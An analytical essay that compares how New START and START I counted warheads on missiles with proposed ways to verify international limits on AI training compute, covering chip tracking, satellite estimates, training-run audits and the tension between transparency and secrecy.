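The firmer difference is that a warhead's effectiveness has a limit. Once a warhead is almost certain to destroy its silo, more accuracy adds almost nothing, and silos are too far apart for one explosion to destroy two. The attacker in Bunn and Tsipis's analysis needed two warheads for each silo. Perfect accuracy would have reduced that to one, so 1,000 warheads could still have destroyed at most 1,000 silos. Accuracy mattered even less against cities, which were never hard to hit. A cap on warheads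 therefore always limited how many separate targets an attacker could destroy. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a model trained with 10^26 operations could eventually do.

### Compute as a first filter

The main defense of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), appeared while the US executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations was still in force. It proposes compute as an initial filter to pick out the few models that regulators should examine closely, but does not claim that compute measures risk well. Compute is known in advance, easy to calculate, and roughly proportional to cost, so small companies mostly stay below the threshold. Other measures, such as test results or the number of users, are more closely related to risk but come too late to serve as a first filter.

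Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, was harsher that year. In a passage quoted by Ansari, she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooked the thresholds' purpose. A threshold used as a filter only has to be good enough to decide where to look, and regulators can update it.

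The later evidence supports each side on a different point. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of what the strongest models can do, so a compute filter will usually catch the most advanced models of the day. But Heim and Koessler expected the link between a given threshold and risk to weaken gradually. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, if a threshold were reviewed every two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 100 between reviews, and many models below the threshold would be as capable as those that had prompted it.

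One obvious fix is to count "effective compute", the actual operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. This would track ability more closely, but regulators would need to agree on an efficiency figure, and published estimates differ too much for that. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), researchers remain divided over using compute, with a middle group that would use it only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

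*The Closing Window* (2026) considers the possibility that catastrophically dangerous training will one day fit on a single consumer GPU, at which point governments could no longer control it by monitoring compute. A consumer GPU sustaining 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If dangerous training took 10^26 operations today, efficiency gains would bring it down to that amount in about nine years at threefold a year, or in four to five years at tenfold. Nobody has shown that efficiency can improve that far.

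Most of this debate is about compute thresholds that trigger a closer look, whereas a cap determines whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute thresholds as a filter but opposes using them to make that decision, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is. Scher and colleagues still want a cap, and they would set it very low to account for the uncertainty.

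## How the number of warheads on a missile was checked

Neither government could count all of the other's warheads, and American officials never required a full count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Under that standard, inspectors might miss a few extra warheads but should detect several hundred.

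### Watching from outside

The treaties use the term "national technical means" for each country's own intelligence equipment, such as satellites, radar and radio receivers. These systems supplied most of the information about compliance. Countries could use them without the other side's permission, but they worked much better if the other side didn't hide its weapons. START I therefore banned most forms of concealment, including at test ranges, and banned interference with these systems. Countries could still use ordinary covers and shelters at missile bases.

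Satellites could find a silo without showing what it was for. In 1973 the United States found about 150 new silos of a different design in Soviet missile fields, although SALT I had banned new ICBM silos. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centers, and the United States accepted this in 1977. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) criticized Soviet conduct but found it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles, since a program that large could not stay hidden.

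Satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a deployed missile. In flight tests, however, radar could track each reentry vehicle as the bus released it, so SALT II and START I relied heavily on the number tested. The rule was based on the assumption that a government would not trust a missile to carry more warheads than had been tested on it.

Simulated releases also counted. Under START I, releasing a decoy did not count as long as the procedure looked different from releasing a warhead. But a test showed only how many warheads a type of missile could carry. The Minuteman III had flown with seven reentry vehicles, and no radar could confirm that the missiles in silos carried three.

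### Encrypted test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel flow to its engineers. This data is called telemetry. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record it and use it to estimate the missile's throw-weight or follow what the bus is doing. The tester can prevent this by encrypting the signal.

American critics were complaining about encryption before SALT II. The Soviet Union had encrypted signals from tests of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that SALT I did not limit. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts later decoded some of them and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing that weight with fuel would have given it intercontinental range. A photograph of the missile would not have shown this kind of reserve capacity.

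As a compromise, SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. But the two governments had not agreed on which measurements verification required. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, and the Americans declined to say, because answering would have revealed what they could intercept and how they used it.

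START I replaced this judgment with a rule. The US State Department text required each side to broadcast all the measurements from every flight test, then hand over the tapes and the data needed to interpret them. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and storing the data in a capsule for later recovery. Each side could still use encryption or capsules on up to eleven flights a year, but on no more than four for any one type of missile with a bus. A flight that used both methods counted twice.

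Telemetry mattered less under New START, which had no limit on throw-weight and counted warheads on the missiles themselves. *New START ABA*, the official American analysis of the treaty, describes the exchange of telemetry as a way to provide transparency. Disputes about the older rules continued after START I expired. According to The Hindu, Russia complained in 2010 that the United States had withheld data from some Trident II launches on the grounds that the missiles were British.

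### Declarations

START I and New START also required each country to declare its weapons. Under START I, a shared database listed the weapons and their locations, and each country had to report changes through special communication centers. The recipient had to acknowledge each report within an hour. Under New START, the two countries updated the database every six months and reported movements in between.

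New START also required a permanent identifier, in effect a serial number, on every missile and heavy bomber. If inspectors found a missile whose number was missing from the database or listed at another base, they had evidence of a false declaration. START I had mostly reserved identifiers for mobile missiles, which are harder to count from above. But according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, it treated the Peacekeeper as a mobile missile for this purpose, so each one had an identifier and Soviet monitors could watch its production.

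A declaration gives inspectors a specific number to test, though it is only a country's own statement. If inspectors find a different number, a government that put a false one in writing can't easily call the difference a misunderstanding.

### Opening the missile

Both treaties allowed ten inspections of deployed missiles a year, but the inspectors were checking different things.

| | START I | New START |
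|---|---|---|
| Inspections of warheads on missiles | 10 a year, at most two at any base | 10 "Type One" a year, shared with bombers |
| Other short-notice inspections | 15 of declared or suspect sites, 3 of former sites | 8 "Type Two" a year |
| Total | 28 | 18 |
| What inspectors confirmed about a missile | No more warheads than the number attributed to its type | The number declared for that missile |

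The total of 28 comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, which describes checking the actual load as a significant improvement. Access fell by less than New START's smaller quota suggests, because inspectors on a Type One visit to a missile base could check both the warheads on a deployed missile and the stored missiles at the base's maintenance facility. START I had treated these as separate inspections.

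The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* and the Congressional Research Service describe how a New START inspection of a silo-based missile worked:

1. The team landed at an agreed airport and named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour, a freeze took effect: the base could not begin any work on installing or removing reentry vehicles, or open any silo door that was closed.
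2. At the base, the hosts handed over a list of the number of warheads on each missile. Only then did the inspectors choose one.
3. At the silo, the inspectors checked its coordinates with a satellite receiver. They watched the opening from no more than 50 meters away while the crew removed the missile's front section. The hosts had to show that any vehicle entering or leaving the area contained no reentry vehicles.
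4. If the crew moved the front section to a building, the inspectors could follow it there. They first checked that the room contained no other reentry vehicles, and then watched or sealed the exits while the crew removed the nose cone and put covers over the contents.
5. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five meters away and count the covered reentry vehicles. Afterward the team searched the room and the space under the nose cone for any that the crew might have taken off.

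The procedure was nearly the same under START I. The US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* also gives 15 minutes and five meters.

### What the covers hid

The covers let inspectors count the reentry vehicles but hid almost everything else, including the warheads' design and yield. Inspectors also could not tell whether a reentry vehicle held a nuclear warhead, but this gave a cheater no advantage because empty and conventional ones still counted toward the limit.

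The hosts could also cover the platform on which the reentry vehicles stood. Inspectors under New START could therefore confirm that a missile carried one warhead without seeing whether it had empty places for two more. The inspection was meant to check only the number of warheads actually on the missile.

A host could claim that a warhead was a decoy or some other object on the platform, so the hosts had to satisfy the inspectors that any such object was not nuclear. The hosts could do this with a neutron detector. They first measured the natural background at least 50 meters away, then set the cutoff at that count plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, an object passed if it averaged 140 or less. Random variation in a count is usually about the size of its square root, so a harmless object would almost never fail. The treaty did not let inspectors point the detector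 at the declared warheads.

The best-documented complaint about covers involved the SS-25, a Russian mobile missile that START I counted as carrying one warhead. Its cover was so bulky that American inspectors could not directly confirm that only one reentry vehicle was underneath. The Washington Times (2010) reported that an earlier American review had accused Moscow of blocking inspections of mobile missile warheads, and that some specialists feared a large hidden stockpile.

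The US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes a solution that the United States and Russia found at a Russian base in February 2006. Russian crews demonstrated the cover, and both sides recorded its dimensions, including a length of 229 centimeters and an inner ring 87 centimeters across. At later inspections, the Americans would measure the cover again and put seals on a wire threaded through its rear frame, so that nobody could take the frame apart unnoticed. If the dimensions were within 5 percent of those recorded and the seals were intact, the inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads, apparently because a cover assembled the same way had no room for a second reentry vehicle.

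For this missile, the treaty's most intrusive inspection therefore depended on measuring a cover, which the United States accepted. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports that the State Department considered the dispute resolved and found that Russia had kept to START I's central limits for all 15 years. Russia had its own complaints, including that the United States had not proved that its converted B-1 bombers could never carry nuclear weapons again.

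A similar objection came up under New START. In 2018 Russia would not confirm that the United States had met the limits, because it could not verify the conversion of 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018). Showing that a launcher can never be used again is much harder than counting the warheads on a missile, which takes 15 minutes, because the inspector has to judge what the owner could do to the launcher later.

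### What ten inspections can find

Ten inspections a year cover only a small part of a force with hundreds of missiles. Suppose a country has 400 Minuteman IIIs, declares one warhead on each, and secretly puts three on 40 of them. Each randomly chosen missile has a 90 percent chance of being one of the honest ones, so the chance that ten inspections find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

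This treats the inspections as independent. If the inspectors never choose the same missile twice, the chance rises slightly, to about 66 percent. The table gives the result for other amounts of cheating, assuming the same missiles stay overloaded.

| Overloaded missiles, out of 400 | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 79% |
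| 40 | 80 | 65% | 96% |
| 100 | 200 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Inspections often miss small violations but usually catch large ones, which fits the American standard that verification should detect militarily significant cheating. Eighty extra warheads would be about 5 percent of New START's limit of 1,550. A government that deployed 200 extra would almost certainly be caught within a year.

The real odds of finding an overloaded missile were probably lower, because the calculation assumes that all ten inspections went to one type of missile, while New START's quota also had to cover submarines and bombers. Ten inspections spread evenly over the invented force of 690 missiles would find at least one of the 40 overloaded ones only 45 percent of the time. Inspectors also could not visit a submarine at sea. But they might know from intelligence where to look, which would raise the odds.

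How well this deters cheating depends on the stakes. If cheating brings a gain only when it goes undiscovered, a 65 percent chance of discovery makes it worth trying only if the gain is nearly twice the loss from getting caught. It is hard to imagine 80 extra warheads bringing that large a gain, since the other side could respond by loading hundreds of its own. With only four overloaded missiles, discovery is much less likely and the gain needs to be only about a tenth of the loss, but eight extra warheads would hardly change anything.

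This calculation applies only to secret cheating. A government that plans to leave the treaty and then load its missiles has no reason to hide extra warheads on them beforehand, and inspections do not deter it.

### Transparency and exposure

Inspectors could have learned much more with better instruments and fewer covers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers an explanation for why governments don't allow this. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promises, but the same information can expose its weapons to attack or help an adversary defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can detect cheating and still leave the inspected country secure. Otherwise, the two sides may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

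Inspectors could count warheads on missiles within those limits. Silos don't move and satellites had already photographed them, so giving inspectors their coordinates revealed little. Submarines depend on staying hidden at sea, but inspectors saw them only in port. An adversary who counts the cones under a set of covers learns how many targets the missile can attack, but not how to stop it. Telemetry was more sensitive because it reveals how well a missile performs, which may be why both sides wanted eleven exempt flights a year.

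The trade-off can also change with experience. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker counts no known major failures in the strongest systems, including START I and New START, though that count would not include undetected violations.

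How strictly an arms control agreement is verified seems to depend at least as much on politics as on the danger of the weapon. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I came first with 58.7 and New START second with 56.8, while the treaty banning biological weapons got 18.8. The paper attributes the high scores to two rivals that had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores, so the large gaps mean more than the roughly two points between START I and New START.

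### When the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. The two countries continued to exchange data and notifications.

In August 2022, six months after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022) describes Russia's complaint that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors and flight crews to get visas and other documents. The United States denied that its sanctions prevented inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia then called off a November meeting of the commission that handled such disputes, and that the State Department found it could not certify Russian compliance.

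On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia promised to stay within the central limits but stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. The United States later withheld its own in response.

American intelligence could still estimate the size of the Russian force, but less precisely. At the end of 2022, with data exchanges still running, the State Department believed that Russia was probably under 1,550 warheads and that any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2023). The department was less certain in its report for 2024. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2025) reported that the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 for most of the year and might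 have exceeded it by a small number at times.

Even ten inspections a year would probably have missed an excess of a few warheads. The loss of declarations increased the uncertainty, because there was no longer a stated number for each missile for an inspector to disprove. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* notes that inspections had also discouraged false declarations. Until the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but it had to estimate how many warheads their missiles carried.

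## How a limit on training compute could be checked

New START gave inspectors fifteen minutes to count the reentry vehicles on a missile. An inspector checking a limit on training compute would have to find out how many AI chips a country has and where they are, what the chips have been doing, and whether any single training run went over the limit. Only the chip count is much like counting silos, because chips look the same after a training run as they did before it.

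Current rules mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that European and American compute thresholds both depended on these reports, with no independent technical check.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

In 2023 Baker concluded, with some qualifications, that checking very large training runs would be no harder than the hardest work nuclear inspectors had already done. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Governments might also fear spying, but they have let foreign inspectors stand a few meters from covered warheads. Baker roughly estimated that data center inspections would cost less than, or about as much as, the inspections countries already accept at civilian nuclear plants.

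Somebody first has to develop a way to check what a chip has done. The method must protect the owner's secrets, resist tampering and not cost too much. Governments would also need to set up a modest inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Baker considered only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and the cost estimate assumes that consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules.

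The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under its standard agreements, no country is known to have taken a significant quantity from a plant the agency was watching. But the inspections missed secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built, which was a serious failure. Some of Iraq's were in buildings next to the declared ones, and its program came to light only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then got wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

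American and Russian missile inspectors also visited only declared facilities. That was less of a problem for them, because satellites could find a missile silo.

### Six ways to check the same thing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that covers both declared and undeclared activity. An inspector would check that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large data center was missing from the list. The scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheater needs only one gap.

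They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle do the entire job:

- security features built into AI chips, which make the chips keep a signed record of their work
- devices on the network that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running parts of the declared work
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
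- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three layers need no new technology and could start soon. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could give the prohibited part of the work to a small, carefully watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who know about the work. They think a determined country could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

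The scheme covers "large-scale" computing, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the European threshold of 10^25, but four times the cap of 10^24 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A scheme designed to detect runs of this size could miss smaller ones that the draft would ban.

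### How many chips there are, and where

New chips are the easier ones to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data center.

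Monitoring chip factories would have a nuclear precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A chip is much easier to smuggle than a missile, though, so inspectors would have to keep checking chips after they left the factory.

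Customs agencies already have a version of this problem, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be working in about a year:

- An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. This is cheap, but people can forge documents.
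- Inspectors visit the data center and compare serial numbers with the records. They can also direct a remote tour by video, which costs less but is easier to stage.
- The exporter asks the owner to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who has sold them can't do it.
- Trusted servers time how long a chip takes to answer a signal.

The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server five milliseconds after the server sends its question, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the server can verify which chip sent it.

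Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location, and chips probably need better protection before the method can be relied on. Much of this disagreement seems to be about who would be trying to cheat. A smuggling ring is less likely to break into a chip than a government with a large intelligence service.

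Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers that had already been shipped, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials against a list received in advance and confirm that the machines run.

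### What outsiders can estimate

Satellites can do part of the checking without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a large data center is recognizable by its combination of big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Satellites can't see the chips, though, because they are indoors.

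Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show how far an outsider can get. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. They worked out its capacity in stages:

1. Satellite photographs showed three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone had very few cooling towers, so it probably didn't hold powerful AI chips.
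2. In the other two zones, four finished buildings had dense cooling equipment. Its type, size and number implied that the computers inside could draw about 286 megawatts.
3. Water vapor over a cooling tower and the blurred images of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four were running.
4. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay before installation, suggested which chips would have filled those three buildings: about 105,000 of one model and 8,000 of an older one.
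5. The newer model does about 76 percent as much work as an Nvidia H100. The total came to 81,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the estimated range is far below Colossus 2's capacity, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

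The estimate is much less useful for enforcing a limit. At 40 percent of top speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, but given the range above, it could take anywhere from 20 to 80 days. The same relative uncertainty in a count of 1,550 warheads would give a range of about 700 to 2,700, which no American government would have accepted as verification. The photographs also can't show whether the chips spent those 36 days on one training run or on answering customers' queries.

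National totals are even harder to check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports one estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, made by adding up chip supply (including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services), and another of 2.8 million, made by adding up the computing work Chinese companies do. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate involved a good deal of guessing by someone who already knew the first.

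### Sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of each to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation fell. Tracking new chips and watching known ones still work as the limit falls, though they get more expensive, because inspectors deal with each chip separately. But a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are many more ordinary buildings to check.

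Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers sites that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary businesses, but 100,000 chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

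Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, but it would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 in three days. Satellites are therefore a fairly good check on a high limit but a poor one on a low limit.

If inspectors manage to track all new chips, hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement, because nobody can add to the secret stock later and old chips break down. But better training methods would make the surviving chips more useful every year, so the problem might not shrink.

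### What the chips were doing

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari reports that software trained on this data can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to fool it.

Even if no one cheats, 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten training runs and about fifty other jobs. Inspectors will have to look into every alarm, and about five out of six will be false.

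Training is also getting harder to distinguish from inference as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which is the same work it does for customers. An inspector who sees chips generating text can't easily tell whether somebody will use that text to improve the model.

One approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that no one has to guess what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data center into small groups of chips, for example 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 400 gigabytes. A group that generates 100,000 tokens of text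 a second sends out less than a megabyte a second. A link limited to one megabyte a second could therefore carry the text, but a single exchange of corrections would take more than four days, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges.

Inspectors could limit communication between groups of chips with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code, but the limit would also hinder harmless work with images or video. Developers may find ways to train with less communication, so the limit would need regular review. Each group could also still train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would take about sixty years to reach 10^26 operations, but only seven or eight months to reach 10^24.

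Alternatively, the inspector can use accounting, which means estimating all the work the chips could have done, subtracting the work the operator declared, and asking about the rest. Power meters and other sensors help with the estimate. If a declared job took longer or used more electricity than it should have, the chips may also have been doing other work.

How well this works depends on how accurate the accounts are. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the accounts are accurate to within 5 percent, about 6 × 10^25 operations could go undetected, which is six times the European threshold. To detect an undeclared run of 10^24 operations, the inspector would need accounts accurate to within about a tenth of one percent. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit situations where a small undeclared fraction doesn't matter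 much.

### Whether one run stayed under the limit

To check a particular training run, the inspector needs a record of it that the developer can't change later without being detected. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with the code and data used since the last copy. To protect its secrets, the developer keeps these files and gives the inspector only a digital fingerprint of them each time, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the files.

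After the training run, the inspector picks some of the saved copies of the model at random. A separate computer repeats the training from each chosen copy to the next saved copy and checks that the result nearly matches it. The inspector then adds up the operations in the full record.

Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats thirty of them. The chance of catching at least one false segment is about 96 percent if the developer invented 10 percent of the segments, but only 26 percent if the developer invented 1 percent. Repeating thirty segments takes 3 percent of the compute used in the original run, which is a practical amount. For a run of 10^25 operations, 1,000 H100s could finish the check in about nine days.

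The hard part is finding a computer that both sides trust to run the test. The developer doesn't want a rival government to copy the model, and the inspector doesn't want to use a machine the developer controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the building, so that little more than a pass or fail result gets out. Nobody has built such a facility at the necessary scale. A developer might also be able to pass the test with a false record, and researchers don't yet have a complete defense against this.

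Re-running the declared training can show that it happened, but not that no other training came before or after it, so the record also has to include where the model's starting weights came from. Otherwise a developer could present the second half of a long run as a short one.

Training spread over several sites causes a similar difficulty. Ten data centers may be able to work together to train one larger model, whereas ten missiles can't be combined into a larger one. Each data center could truthfully report computing below the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips might combine in this way, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

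Monitoring the connections between sites would help check a limit on training compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the line between a data center and the outside world that would record the traffic, so that both sides could rely on the record in later checks. This would cover only data centers that had installed the device.

A more direct solution is for the chip to count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were made for finding faults, and software can access them. A counter that a government could trust would need better protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a further step, in which secure devices attached to the chips confirm that a training run met the rules without revealing its size. These devices provide no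 information about data centers that don't have them, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### What is ready

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Declared chips are where they should be | Could start now, given access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Satellite images | Large sites exist, and roughly how big they are | Works now above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
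| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Timing a chip's answers | A chip is near its declared location | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Recognizing training from usage data | A job is probably training | Works now if the operator cooperates (Ansari) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The chips can't join a large run | Small changes to existing technology (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
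| Secure processors added to existing chips | The chips did the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Counters inside new chips | How many operations each chip performed | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread (Ansari) |

Most methods that work now check the number and location of chips. Methods for checking the size of a training run are mostly still being researched.

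The timelines also start only when someone funds the work. The estimate of under two years for added processors dates from November 2024, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed such devices among those without a working prototype.

Counters inside new chips would take between five and a half and eight years to become common. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would by then take between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23. The counters would therefore have to detect much smaller runs than the ones that prompted governments to ask for them.

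Scher and colleagues say that if governments wanted an agreement before remote monitoring was good enough, inspectors would probably have to be in the data centers all the time, or the chips would have to stay switched off. Either would be far more intrusive than New START's eighteen inspections a year.

Occasional visits would do little to catch a training run, because a run can start and finish between two visits and its owner can then copy the model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring of things like electricity use and chip exports. In their data on 33 arms control treaties, international agencies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. They also propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, since governments hesitate to accuse a country with powerful friends.

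The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which countries keep acquiring computing power. As they acquire more, a country that secretly resumes training reaches the old frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to react. A monitoring system that gave enough warning in the first year might not give enough in the third.

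### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. The argument extends Coe and Vaynman's point that the information needed to check compliance can also help an adversary.

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training. To check a declaration, a monitor might look at the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its research. Unlike a silo, which holds only a missile, a data center may host a commercial product, a medical project and a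 military program at the same time.

AI increases the risk that compliance data will reveal secrets, because it is getting better at drawing conclusions from small pieces of information. A list of harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can also keep the data and analyze it again in five years with better systems.

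Daley infers a feedback loop from this. A government that fears spying gives the monitors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the government's fear of spying.

Daley starts with the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist could have said which number was right, because that depended on how much risk each government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

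Better instruments did not fully solve that problem. According to Baker, the sensor network built for a later ban on all nuclear tests has detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but the ban has never taken effect. The reasons go beyond verification, since the treaty needs approval from a long list of specific countries.

The history of missile inspections is evidence for the opposite, since stronger checks followed weaker ones. Daley describes how a loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it would be. The loop probably matters least for counting chips, since inspectors who count the chips in a building learn little that they couldn't already estimate from a satellite photograph. It matters most for checking a training run, where the evidence is the developer's code, data and weights.

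Daley offers three ways to slow the loop, and doesn't expect any of them to stop it.

The main way to protect secrets is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, and that lets the inspected country confirm this for itself. Daley calls this "filterability". Covers on warheads were a simple version. For AI, researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six small test problems, which is a long way from a system that could withstand a hostile government. Even such a system would not stop intelligence agencies from learning secrets by other means.

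Daley also wants experts to test objections, such as the claim that a country could hide a large run. A team that both sides trust would try to hide one under agreed conditions and publish how likely the method is to work, without publishing instructions. Opponents could then no longer treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement is worthless. But trusting the team may be as hard for both sides as trusting the inspectors.

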